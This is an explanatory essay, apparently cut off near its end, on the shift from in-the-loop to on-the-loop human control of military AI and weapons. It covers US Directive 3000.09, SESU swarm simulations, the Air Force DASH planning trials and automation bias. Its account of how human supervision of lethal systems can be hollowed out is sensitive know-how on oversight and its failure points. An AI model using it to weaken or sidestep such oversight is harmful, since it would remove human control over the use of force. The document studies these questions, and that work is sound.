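# The shift from "in-the-loop" to "on-the-loop" control of military systems and what it offers commanders

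## What "in the loop" and "on the loop" mean

Military writers use "in the loop" and "on the loop" to describe how far a machine may go before a person has to act. A person is in the loop when the machine cannot take a given action until that person approves it. A person is on the loop when the machine acts by itself while the person watches and can stop or redirect it. When no one can step in while the machine acts, the usual phrase is "out of the loop". Armed forces are now moving some systems from in-the-loop to on-the-loop control, and advocates expect the change to free commanders from the details of execution and give them more time to think.

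### The loop and its supervisor

The idea of a loop comes from control engineering. A thermostat reads the temperature of a room, compares it with a setting, switches the heating on or off, and reads again. Each action changes the next reading, so sensing, deciding and acting form a loop. Soldiers mostly know the idea from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who described combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting (the "OODA loop") and argued that the side which completes it faster gains the advantage. For an attack on a particular target, the American armed forces use a more detailed sequence called the kill chain, whose steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Here "fix" means to pin down the target's position, and "target" means to choose whether to attack it and with what.

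Engineers use the term "supervisory control" when a person sets goals and limits for an automatic system, monitors it and intervenes, instead of working the loop by hand. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the idea with William Ferrell in the 1960s, partly for controlling machines on the Moon. A radio signal takes about two and a half seconds to travel there and back, so an operator on Earth who steers a mechanical arm directly has to move it a little, wait, look, and move it again. It works better to send a short instruction, let a computer beside the arm run the loop through its own sensors and motors, and check the result.

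Sheridan later listed the supervisor's jobs as planning, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from what happened. The supervisor monitors and intervenes while the machine is acting, and does the other jobs before or after.

Writers have never used these terms consistently. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) reproduces part of an early diagram by Sheridan and his co-authors, in which a sensor and an actuator form a loop that runs without a person, and a longer circuit lets a person monitor, operate or reprogram it. The paper describes that person as "in the loop". In military usage, the same person would be "on the loop" if the machine carried on without waiting for approval.

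The best-known statement of the military usage is in Human Rights Watch's November 2012 report, *Losing Humanity*. *Losing Humanity* classifies robotic weapons by the part a person plays. In-the-loop weapons select targets and deliver force only on a human command. On-the-loop weapons do both under the oversight of an operator who can override them, and out-of-the-loop weapons do both with no human input or interaction. The report argues for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, among which it includes on-the-loop weapons with supervision so limited that the person is, in effect, out of the loop.

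The three terms describe a person's relation to one action, not to a whole machine. A pilot who watches while an aircraft holds its own course is on the loop for flying. If the same aircraft cannot release a missile until the pilot approves, the pilot is in the loop for firing. The description "an on-the-loop drone" is therefore incomplete unless it names the action.

### One drone and one vehicle

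Suppose a commander wants to stop supply trucks on a stretch of road and sends an armed drone to patrol it. The drone's camera picks up a vehicle, and its software locates the vehicle, tracks it and classifies it as a military truck. Up to this point, all three arrangements can be the same.

With a person in the loop, the drone needs an operator's approval to move from "target" to "engage". It sends the operator the picture and the classification and keeps tracking the truck. The operator looks at the picture, perhaps asks for another angle, checks the rules, and approves or refuses the strike. If the operator is busy or the radio fails, the drone does not strike.

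With a person on the loop, much of the human work shifts to before take-off. The commander's staff enter the stretch of road, the hours of the patrol and the kind of vehicle the drone may attack. When the drone finds a match, it shows the supervisor what it is about to do and starts doing it. The supervisor can call off the attack or send the drone elsewhere, but if the supervisor does nothing, the drone fires. The veto window is the time between the supervisor's first chance to see what the drone is about to do and the last moment anyone can stop it. The drone's designers largely decide how long this window is. If the drone circles for thirty seconds after announcing its target, the window is thirty seconds minus any delay in the radio link. A drone that fires as soon as it recognises a target leaves almost no time to intervene, though its makers could still describe it as having a person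 on the loop.

With everyone out of the loop, the staff enter the same road, hours and vehicle type, but no one can intervene after launch because the drone has either no working link or no built-in way to abort. A supervisor learns of the strike from the assessment afterwards, if the drone can send one.

The drone can receive the same instructions before launch in the on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop cases. If so, they differ only in the supervisor's ability to abort, which a lost link (the loss of communication between a machine and its supervisor) can remove in mid-flight. An inattentive person in the loop lets a real military truck escape, whereas an inattentive person on the loop lets the drone destroy a bus that the software mistook for a truck.

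### The Air Force forecast of 2009

American planners were using "on the loop" before Human Rights Watch published its classification. The United States Air Force (2009) used the phrase in its *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047*, a long-range plan for drones, in a section on the path to autonomy. The planners forecast that faster computing would, by 2047, cut the time needed to complete Boyd's cycle to microseconds or nanoseconds, and that the cycle would shrink towards a direct step from perceiving to acting. They therefore expected people to be "increasingly" on the loop, "monitoring the execution of certain decisions", but gave no date for that change.

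They also attached conditions. Political and military leaders would first have to settle whether machines should make lethal decisions at all, in what circumstances, within what limits, and who would answer for mistakes. If leaders allowed some autonomy, commanders would have to be able to adjust it by type of mission, and in some cases by phase of a mission, much as they already set rules of engagement (orders stating when, where and against whom force may be used) for the people under them. A commander might, for instance, let a drone choose its own route to an area but require approval for everything it does there. Supervisors would be able to override the system or change its level of autonomy instantly during a mission.

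These conditions are hard to reconcile with the forecast. A person cannot override a decision that takes a nanosecond while the machine is making it. At that speed, a person can only stop the mission between decisions or restrict what the machine may do from then on. The Air Force's account makes most sense for actions that unfold slowly even when the decision behind them is quick, such as a flight across a country. Some of its examples are of this kind, and harmless. The planners expected future large aircraft to taxi, refuel on the ground and load standard pallets with people only monitoring.

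Similar language has since reached American targeting doctrine, the official procedure for choosing what to fire at. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (June 2026) reports that the armed forces revised the doctrine in April without announcing it. The new text describes current practice as "human in the loop" systems, in which a person initiates actions, and looks ahead to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems, but that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg News that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is compatible with the doctrine, because the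 official was describing the present and the doctrine's chapter is about the future. The official's wording does leave open the possibility that nobody is in the loop for decisions not considered critical.

### Weapons that act and software that proposes

Public debate about AI in war often confuses two different jobs. One is supervising a weapon that acts on its own, like the drone on the road. The other is approving what software proposes, which may be a target, a ranked list of targets, or a course of action (a candidate plan for carrying out a military task). A staff officer who reviews a proposed target is in the loop by any definition, because no strike happens until the officer agrees. A supervisor watching an armed drone that needs no approval is on the loop. Even so, the staff officer may not have more control than the supervisor.

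*'A moral red line'?*, an AFP report of November 2026 by Rabechault and Zamora, quotes Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, who said US forces engaged as many as 1,000 targets in a day during that year's American and Israeli war against Iran. That is an average of one target about every 86 seconds. The figure cannot show that anyone approved targets carelessly, because it does not include how many people reviewed them, how long each took, or how many targets planners had prepared weeks earlier. It does show why Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations asked in the same report what kind of supervision would ensure that operators use their own judgement rather than rubber-stamp the machine's recommendations. Her concern is what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

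A person in the loop who approves whatever the system proposes may have less control than a person on the loop who watches one machine closely, knows the area and has a minute to call it off. Being in the loop therefore does not always mean having more control, though requiring approval still forces a pause and identifies who made the decision.

The confusion also affects which rules apply. Rickli called the agenda of the November talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons "very narrow" because it left out much of AI's use on the battlefield, particularly target generation. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, argues for treating the software-driven kill chain as a weapon system in its own right and updating the official definition of a lethal autonomous weapon to match, though American policy defines these weapons differently.

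### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09. The department first issued it in November 2012 and replaced the text in January 2023. It covers weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It excludes cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms and any autonomous system that is not a weapon system. On a plain reading, the last exclusion applies to most stand-alone software that proposes targets.

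Its central requirement is that designers build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force. This does not require a person to approve each strike, although many readers think it does. In the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, the analyst Kelley Sayler explains that this judgment concerns how, when, where and why to employ the weapon. A person assesses the surroundings and decides to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. Sayler states explicitly that the requirement does not mean a human in the loop.

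The directive has its own vocabulary, which lines up with the loop terms only roughly:

- A semi-autonomous weapon, the nearest match for "in the loop", engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group. A model of tank does not, so an operator who launches a weapon against any tank of a certain type in a valley has not selected a target in this sense.
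- An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon, the nearest match for "on the loop", is an autonomous weapon whose design lets operators step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including when the weapon malfunctions.

Supervised weapons are thus a kind of autonomous weapon in the directive, whereas the Congressional Research Service equates "autonomous" with "out of the loop" and treats supervised weapons as a separate category. Two officials can therefore agree on the facts about a system and still disagree about whether it is autonomous. The semi-autonomous category includes "fire and forget" missiles, even though they home in on a target by themselves after launch, provided that operators' procedures maximize the chance that the seeker will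 find only the targets they selected. The operator is in the loop when choosing the target but may be out of the loop during the missile's flight.

By definition, a weapon is supervised only if its operator can stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable, a condition missing from the everyday phrase "on the loop". The Department of Defense also requires a weapon to finish its engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander and operators intended, or else to end the engagement or ask for more operator input. Operators must get clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

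Supervised weapons can also be exempt from an extra review. Most autonomous weapons need approval from two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development, and again before fielding. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against attacks too sudden or too numerous to handle otherwise, as long as they target objects, not people. The same exemption covers supervised weapons that protect drones and uncrewed vessels. In such attacks, waiting for a person's approval could mean losing the base or ship. Supervised weapons that target people still need the review, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive it in cases of urgent military need.

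None of this prohibits weapons with humans entirely out of the loop, and this became a contract issue in early 2026, when the Pentagon asked AI companies to permit "all lawful purposes" for their models. Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, refused to allow use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass domestic surveillance, and its chief executive said that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The government then moved to cut the company off from federal work, and the dispute went to court. The Congressional Research Service notes that the department is not publicly known to use any frontier AI model inside an autonomous weapon. But the directive regulates these weapons without banning them, so a promise limited to "lawful" use would not prevent a model from being used in one.

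On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS notes that the directive had no fixed revision cycle before. The deadline was September 3, but no new version was publicly known by early December, so the January 2023 text is the latest available. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends tightening the existing definitions because people routinely conflate semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and lethal autonomous weapons. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the order as a rewrite, so the eventual changes could go further than tightening the definitions.

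Other governments' wording is no more exact. French policy keeps a human in the decision-making loop and bans fully autonomous lethal weapons, but permits "partially autonomous" ones under a commander's "appropriate control". A French admiral told Rabechault and Zamora that what this means varies with the system and the situation. After the American and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Voice of America reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, though no written statement from the talks included this. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) quotes China's account, which was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Either wording would fit a person in the loop or on it.

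### The criticism of loop language

Wilson and colleagues think the vocabulary does more harm than good. Writing about AI decision systems in general, they argue that "human in the loop" suggests safety without specifying what the human does. They call this "humanwashing", by analogy with companies that advertise green credentials they have not earned. They attribute part of the problem to the phrase's two meanings. Keeping a colleague in the loop means passing on information, which the colleague isn't expected to act on. In a control loop, an instruction goes back to the machine and changes its behaviour. A reader told that a commander is "in the loop" may therefore assume the commander controls the system when the commander only receives information from it.

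They add that putting a person into a decision does not reliably improve it, citing a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies. In that review, combinations of people and AI did significantly worse than whichever was better alone. The losses were in decision tasks, while creative tasks showed gains. The findings include no figure for weapons, but they are evidence against treating a human's presence as a safeguard in itself.

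The criticism applies better to some military systems than to others. Wilson and colleagues accept that robots have real loops, with information coming in from sensors and instructions going out to motors. An armed drone has a loop that a supervisor may or may not be connected to. But software that sends a list of targets to a headquarters has no return path, according to their analysis, so calling an officer there "in the loop" means little more than that someone signs off on the list.

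"In the loop" and "on the loop" are best justified as descriptions of a machine's default, a narrower defence than their usual users would like. They specify whether the machine needs a positive instruction before it acts or acts unless someone halts it, which is one of the design questions that Wilson and colleagues themselves want answered. In the example of the truck on the road, the default alone settles what happens when the operator looks away. The terms don't specify what the person can see, how long the veto window lasts, how many other machines need attention, or whether the order to stop will arrive. A commander offered a system with "a human on the loop" knows that it will act if nobody objects, but still has to ask about the rest.

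## What commanders are promised and what trials have measured

Advocates of on-the-loop control usually offer its benefits as a package. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, lists a faster tempo, more courses of action and less mental strain on commanders among the opportunities that AI planning offers. The package contains four claims, and some of them could hold while others fail:

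- Speed: machines plan or carry out an action faster than people can.
- Reach: one commander can direct more force.
- Attention: commanders spend the effort they save on the purpose of an operation, its risks and the enemy's plans.
- Quality: commanders make better decisions as a result.

The speed claim has plenty of official backing. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the US Air Force team working on a new command network, as saying that AI will let operators "deliver lethal effects faster than ever before". DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, had earlier sought to extend the reach of small units. Its *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) describes a programme, begun in 2017, based on the idea of small infantry units using large teams of flying and ground robots. DARPA's *SESU* describes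 a related programme, the System-of-Systems Enhanced Small Unit, which aimed to let 200 to 300 soldiers disrupt or delay an enemy overwhelmingly superior in size and weaponry.

On attention, *Army Futures leveraging mission command for effective Soldier, robot teams* (Lafontaine, 2019) quotes Rob Beckinger, an Army computer scientist who wanted soldiers to keep the "complex cognitive decisions" while robots took on jobs such as reconnaissance over large areas. Colonel Jonathan Zall, from the same Air Force team as Ohlund, later went further, saying in Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* that AI is freeing people for decisions "that require moral judgement". On quality, JAPCC's *Advancing Human–Machine Teaming*, a study by two military centres that work with NATO, expects teams of people and machines to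 improve tempo and support more resilient decision-making.

### Soldiers who kept interrupting

Of the trials, SESU came closest to putting soldiers on the loop. In 2020 an expert on the programme described its simulations at an Army conference where reporters had agreed not to name speakers. Breaking Defense reported that real soldiers commanded simulated swarms that could organise themselves, recognise threats and targets, and deal with them without further orders. The soldiers could have left the swarms alone, but the expert said they "constantly want to interrupt them".

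The researchers thought this interference had three drawbacks, of which delay was the most obvious. A robot that needs permission to fire must send a picture, then wait for someone to look at it and press a button. The expert called this "an eternity at machine speed" and expected an AI that needed approval to lose to one that did not.

Requiring human permission also makes the robot dependent on the network, since it cannot act if its request does not get through. Keeping the link open is hard because it must carry enough information for the supervisor to make a real decision. For lethal force, that means at least one clear picture of the target, and often video, sent while the enemy jams the signal and hunts for the transmitter.

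Soldiers who keep telling the machines what to do also limit them to tactics soldiers would think of. Software that learns by trial and error over thousands or millions of simulated games tries many bad ideas and occasionally finds a very good one that no person had considered. An Army researcher whose team had run hundreds of thousands of virtual fights concluded that commanders should probably not expect such software to behave like a human.

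On-the-loop control is supposed to remove the delay and network dependence of in-the-loop control. But SESU suggests that people with the power to step in may use it so often that the machines still end up waiting for them. Changing a machine's default doesn't necessarily change its supervisor's habits. In an older DARPA test, a pilot even switched off an AI assistant before it could help with the flight because he was convinced it would endanger him, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

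It is harder to say whether the SESU soldiers were wrong to interrupt, because the expert gave no figures for how often they did it and did not say whether it led to better or worse results. The conference speakers called the behaviour micromanagement, but without those results nobody can distinguish it from good supervision. The setting also favoured the machines. Breaking Defense noted that AI of the time could run such swarms only in a "radically simplified" simulation, not in the real world. If simulated robots never mistake a bus for a military truck, a soldier who stops them to check can only lose time, whereas on a real road the check might prevent an attack on a bus. A tactic that looks brilliant in simulation may also succeed only because of what the programmers left out.

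A senior Army scientist at the conference compared the swarms to a car engine, which controls fuel injection without the driver's input. The scientist argued that people should not take part in such decisions and should not be allowed to. This is a good argument for leaving route-finding and formation-keeping to the machines. It is weaker for choosing targets, because the operator may know something that the machine's sensors cannot detect. Breaking Defense also pointed out that nobody lets engines or phones decide when to kill.

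SESU did little to establish the claim about reach either. The Army's physical robotic vehicles were then largely remote-controlled, and each had its own gunner and driver elsewhere. The robots took soldiers out of danger but did not reduce the number of people needed to fight each vehicle.

### The Air Force's planning trials of 2025

The Air Force has published far more numbers than SESU did, but they cover a different job. Its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, is a series of trials in Las Vegas in which software developers build planning tools and military staff try them out. Most of the staff are battle managers, who direct aircraft and match them to tasks. Each trial in 2025 lasted about two weeks and dealt with one small part of command. The Air Force's Transformational Model divides the whole process into 52 decisions.

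In the first trial, in April 2025, American and Canadian staff worked through a combat scenario without AI and then through a similar one with it. According to Breaking Defense, the Air Force's initial analysis found that the staff made decisions seven times faster with AI. They dealt with twice as many "dilemmas", which ranged from striking a target to refuelling friendly aircraft, and produced three times as many valid solutions. The software made errors at about the same rate as people. Because the staff did the run without AI first, practice may explain some of the improvement, though it is unlikely to explain a sevenfold gain in speed.

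DASH-2, in July, covered the choice of weapon for a target that someone had already identified. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) that a task may call for weapons on two different aircraft, a third aircraft to gather intelligence, and a data link between them. Developers from six companies and one military team watched crews do this by hand, then built tools that gave the crews a ranked list of options. The final demonstrations compared crews working alone with crews using the software.

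*Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), published by the Department of War (Department of Defense), reports that AI software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than people working alone, with about the same accuracy.

Other accounts of DASH-2 put the gain in speed between 16-fold and 400-fold. Ohlund gave the lower figure to DefenseScoop. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated the higher one from a comparison by Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the project. Claude said that people took about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action, while the software took roughly eight seconds to produce ten. That makes the software 120 times faster at producing a set of plans and 400 times faster per plan. A battle manager told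 DefenseScoop that the unaided process took about ten minutes, which would change the ratios. The software is much faster on any of these counts. But Ohlund and Claude were timing how quickly software produces a suggestion, and a commander also needs to know how long a person takes to decide whether to use it.

Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour, or some 300 per problem and one every 0.6 seconds. Nobody could have read them all. The software ranked them against the commander's intent and the changing situation, and the battle manager chose from the list, so in practice the ranking eliminated most of the options before any person had considered them.

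Some of the suggestions were also wrong. Claude told reporters in September 2025 that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", and Breaking Defense described the errors as subtle. In his example, the software proposed a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather. Such a plan looks sensible to anyone who doesn't check the weather. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in "all the checks and balances", and expected later versions to do better. He also said that a human would have to stay in the loop for the foreseeable future.

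Claude's account is compatible with the official finding that the software was as accurate as people, because people make mistakes too. But a tool that makes thirty times as many suggestions at the same error rate also makes thirty times as many bad ones, so there is more to check. About 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, though Ohlund said a single fix to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%.

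According to Claude's figures, the software saved nearly 16 minutes. An officer who then examined all ten plans would use up that saving at roughly 95 seconds per plan, which is not long to establish whether every weapon, sensor and supporting aircraft suits the conditions. Officers could check only the top two or three plans and keep most of the time saved, but they would then be relying on the ranking.

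### What lies behind 97% and 48%

In DASH-3, held in September 2025 with American, Canadian and British personnel, the tools this time had to generate whole courses of action for problems such as planning an airstrike, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal or protecting a disabled Navy vessel. Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the tools could produce plans in under a minute, and that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met the same standard.

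Ohlund himself gave most of the reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers chose problems outside the participants' normal training and gave them an hour under pressure. Most of the participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space systems and electronic warfare. One junior airman had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants worked with unclassified approximations of their usual classified networks and performance data, because getting new software approved for those can take months.

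The problems were new to the software too, and everyone received the same briefing package of about 20 pages, including the commander's intent and tables of weapon performance. People forgot or misremembered parts of it under stress, whereas the best tools retained everything, an advantage that would matter in war. Developers at the company behind the 97% score had also prepared the package carefully, putting all the data into a consistent format, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written passages into a form their software could use. In a real operation, somebody would have to repeat this work as the data changed, and any comparison with a human staff should take this work into account.

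The comparison is also between the best tool, at 97%, and human plans generally, at 48%. Comparing the best tool with the best human team, or the average tool with the average team, would be more informative, but the Air Force's account doesn't give scores for the other tools or for individual teams.

Henley explains that the simulation also could not fully include weather, so the organisers introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Planning software can handle such an announcement more easily than it can work out for itself that cloud will blind a particular sensor, which was Claude's example of what had gone wrong two months earlier. The 97% therefore doesn't show that developers have solved this problem. Ohlund said that his team saw no "hallucinations", meaning invented or irrelevant output, but that doesn't rule out plans that overlook the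 weather.

Some outside evidence suggests that AI looks better when people are working on unfamiliar problems. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) describes a year of exercises at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College, where a small number of students had access to a large language model in four of the five exercises. The students used it most when they were working outside their own specialties. In the largest exercise, where many of them did jobs they already knew, they often found its answers redundant. The college didn't score plans the way the Air Force did, and a general language model differs from custom planning software. Still, a staff of experienced specialists working with familiar data would probably score well above 48%.

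Even so, the DASH trials are good evidence for the speed claim. Three trials on different tasks found large gains, and none of the caveats about DASH-3 could plausibly account for the whole drop from 19 minutes to one. The trials are weaker evidence on reach. Staff in the first trial handled twice as many dilemmas, and Ohlund said the output of DASH-2 would let commanders run several kill chains at once. But nobody in either trial was directing real forces, and a commander who receives twice as many workable plans still needs the aircraft, crews and attention to carry them out. Generating a course of action is only one of 13 steps in producing an executable plan, and Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

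DASH also tested staff planning, not the supervision of weapons. The battle managers were in the loop and could ignore a bad suggestion, losing only the time spent reading it. A tool 97% of whose plans are valid may be an excellent adviser, but it could still make three mistakes in every hundred actions if it carried out its own suggestions.

### Newer trials

In May 2026, the Air Force's "multi-decision" trial, known as MASH, linked three kinds of planning tool built by different companies. The first recommended actions against a target, the second ranked the available weapons and other means, and the third added the supporting forces each option would need. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports that software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. This partly answers the complaint that DASH tested only isolated steps, although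 one tool's errors can now feed into another.

The best-known result from MASH is an estimate by one officer, Captain Adam Sochia. He said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier and could now complete five or six in that time, or roughly one every ten minutes. The team had also gained a week's practice, and the developers had spent that week improving the tools in response to the crews' comments. When Ohlund spoke to DefenseScoop, analysts were still analyzing the data, and he would say only that early trends matched the previous trials.

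Another DASH trial followed in July. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that a member of the Space Force led the crew and that the scenario's rules of engagement changed during the exercise. Elizabeth Frost, who led the trial for the Air Force Research Laboratory, said it had shown that a well-designed team of people and machines can "free up an operator's cognitive resources". This bears directly on the attention claim, and researchers from a laboratory unit that studies human performance were there to analyse the work. But the Air Force's account has no figures for how much attention the tools freed or what operators did with it.

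Three captains on a brigade staff in the 101st Airborne Division took AI tools to a training rotation at Fort Polk, Louisiana, and described the results in an account for the Modern War Institute at West Point, published by April 2026. The brigade used AI mainly for clerical work. In one case, a plans officer stood at a map and talked through a defensive operation for twenty minutes while software transcribed him and the officers who added details. Thirty minutes later, the staff had a first draft of the order in the Army's required format.

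The staff produced three complete orders in about 23 hours each, which the captains say is considerably faster than most brigades manage at a training centre. They consider the speed less important than the "cognitive time" it gave the commander and staff to understand the problem, picture the fight and decide what risks to accept. Their account is the best available evidence for the attention claim, but they ran the experiment and liked the result. They did not record how much thinking time they gained, and no similar brigade did the same exercise without AI.

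The captains reported that the tools named the wrong units, inverted phase lines (the lines on a map that coordinate an advance), invented names for control measures and miscalculated travel times by 30 to 60 minutes. Section chiefs caught the mistakes because they treated every draft as unchecked, and the captains warn that any one of them could have led to troops firing on their own side or missing a rendezvous. Checking took up some of the time the tools had saved, though the captains do not say how much.

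### Where the saved time goes

The obvious objection to the attention claim is that faster operations use up the time they save. By Sochia's figures, his team could have finished one tasking in ten minutes and spent the other 40 or 50 thinking about whether it served the commander's purpose, but in the trial they used that time to complete four or five more taskings. They were there to test the tools and hadn't been asked to reflect, so this doesn't prove that a headquarters at war would do the same. But Ohlund presents the tools as a way to give commanders a larger "menu of decisions" faster than before, which would also give them more to decide.

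Competition with an enemy tends to have the same effect. The SESU expert warned that an army that slows its AI to human speed will lose. If that is right, a commander cannot use the saved minutes to reflect, because the enemy will use them to shoot first. The Fort Polk captains partly concede this, writing that Russian and Chinese staffs face the same shortage of thinking time and that the American advantage in tempo would disappear if those staffs adopted AI faster or more effectively. The extreme version is the US Air Force's 2009 forecast of decisions made in nanoseconds, which would leave no time to think.

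Live information can also take up the time saved. The Modern War Institute's *The Clarity Fallacy* argues that when every level of command can watch events as they happen, leaders at the front begin to seek confirmation instead of acting on their commander's intent. A general freed from planning details might therefore spend the extra hour watching a platoon while its leader waits for the general's approval. This plausibly explains why the SESU soldiers kept interrupting, and it would apply to human subordinates as much as to swarms.

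Other critics worry about how speed affects the decision itself. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, opens with a targeting screen on which an AI highlights one building while the aircraft have only minutes of fuel left, suddenly narrowing a wide choice to a single option. In a scenario from Military Strategy Magazine, a machine gives a NATO commander 60 seconds to authorise an attack. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes an officer who has time to read the software's 94 percent confidence score but not to ask what explains the other six percent. The group argues that automation bias gets stronger as deadlines shorten. These scenes show how the problem could arise, but not how often it does. They also raise the question of whether the software's speed should set the human's deadline, which trials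 have mostly not examined.

The officers who defend the attention claim reply that commanders must deliberately protect time to think. The Army already protects planning time for subordinates through its one-third/two-thirds rule, under which a headquarters should use no more than a third of the available time and leave the rest to the units below it. The Fort Polk brigade kept to this rule. The captains want comparable discipline for AI. They would forbid software to write the commander's intent or choose the decisive operation without explicit human validation, name the people who must check each kind of document, and put these limits into standing procedures before an operation begins. Chapa and Cantu also recommend fixed checkpoints at which a planning team must compare its own analysis with the AI's.

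This reply is convincing for planning that takes hours or days. A brigade that saves six hours can reserve two of them for its commander to think, and the enemy is unlikely to notice the difference. The reply is much less convincing for a missile attack or a fight between swarms, where there may be no spare minutes. In those cases the commander has to think beforehand, when setting limits on what the machines may do.

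Advocates also disagree about which work to give to software. In DASH-3, software generated the courses of action. The Fort Polk brigade chose to leave that job to people, and its captains call this their most important finding. Their plans officer built each concept by hand at the map with the commander and the operations officer. Software that supplies finished options removes some of the thinking along with the labour, which matters if commanders come to understand a fight by working out how to win it. If they mainly need to compare good options and choose, building the options by hand is a poor use of their time. No trial has yet compared the two approaches with the same commanders and the same problem.

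### Whether the decisions are better

The claim about quality has the least direct evidence. DASH graders judged whether a plan was viable and tactically valid, a lower standard than whether it was a good idea. A plan to destroy a bridge can be viable even if the commander will need the bridge the next day. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH-3, told Henley that some of the AI's output consisted of "80% solutions" that gave people a starting point.

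It is uncertain whether people improve on the software's plans. The DASH-3 figures compare software with people, but don't include a score for plans that people selected or corrected with the software's help. Since the software scored 97% and people 48%, human changes could easily make the plans worse. People could also catch the 3% of the software's plans that fail, which may include the most dangerous ones. Vaccaro and colleagues found losses when people and AI decide together, which is a reason not to assume that people would improve the plans.

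In *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams* (2024), RAND analyst Ryseff raises the same concern about the armed forces. He warns that if badly organised teams do worse than the software alone, military leaders will have to choose between letting machines act without oversight and giving up an advantage to enemies with fewer scruples. One popular remedy is to have the software provide reasons for its output, but Ryseff is sceptical. He says experiments have repeatedly found that explanations make people more likely to defer to an AI without making the team more accurate. The tools in DASH-2 often gave reasons for their rankings, and DefenseScoop reported that this made battle managers more confident. It would be useful to know whether they were less confident when the ranking was wrong.

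Ryseff would prefer to build machines that are good at what people do badly, and to let soldiers learn how a machine behaves by training with it repeatedly. Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, is more cautious in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. He wants to keep each use of AI narrow enough that experienced operators can sense what the answer should look like and check it. Such a check would have caught the infrared weapon in the clouds, provided the operator knew the weapon. But the same limit would also rule out many of the surprising tactics that impressed the SESU researchers, because an operator cannot check by intuition a move that no person would have thought of. It will therefore be difficult for one tool to give commanders both advice they can judge and ideas beyond their own.

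Ohlund says that future trials will give participants ambiguous problems in which they have to weigh trade-offs and decide "when there is no perfect answer". Such problems are much closer to a commander's work than matching a weapon to a target, but the answers will be harder to grade. To test the quality claim, the Air Force would have to play out the chosen plans against a thinking opponent and compare the results for commanders with and without the tools.

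## How a commander sets limits in advance and answers for them

Before an on-the-loop drone patrol begins, its commander has to specify in the order which trucks the drones may attack. As News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains, the person operating such a weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. The commander therefore approves a kind of target in a kind of place, and that approval is sound only if the order describes both well.

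In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, Elise Annett and James Giordano argue that judgment belongs at this earlier point because a request to approve a strike reaches a person far too late. By then, software may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets. A supervisor who vetoes a strike on a truck, for example, had no say in which road the drones were watching.

### An order that drones can follow

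An order to a human subordinate can leave a lot out. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) expects orders for machines to be more analytical, with many more options and an authorised response to each.

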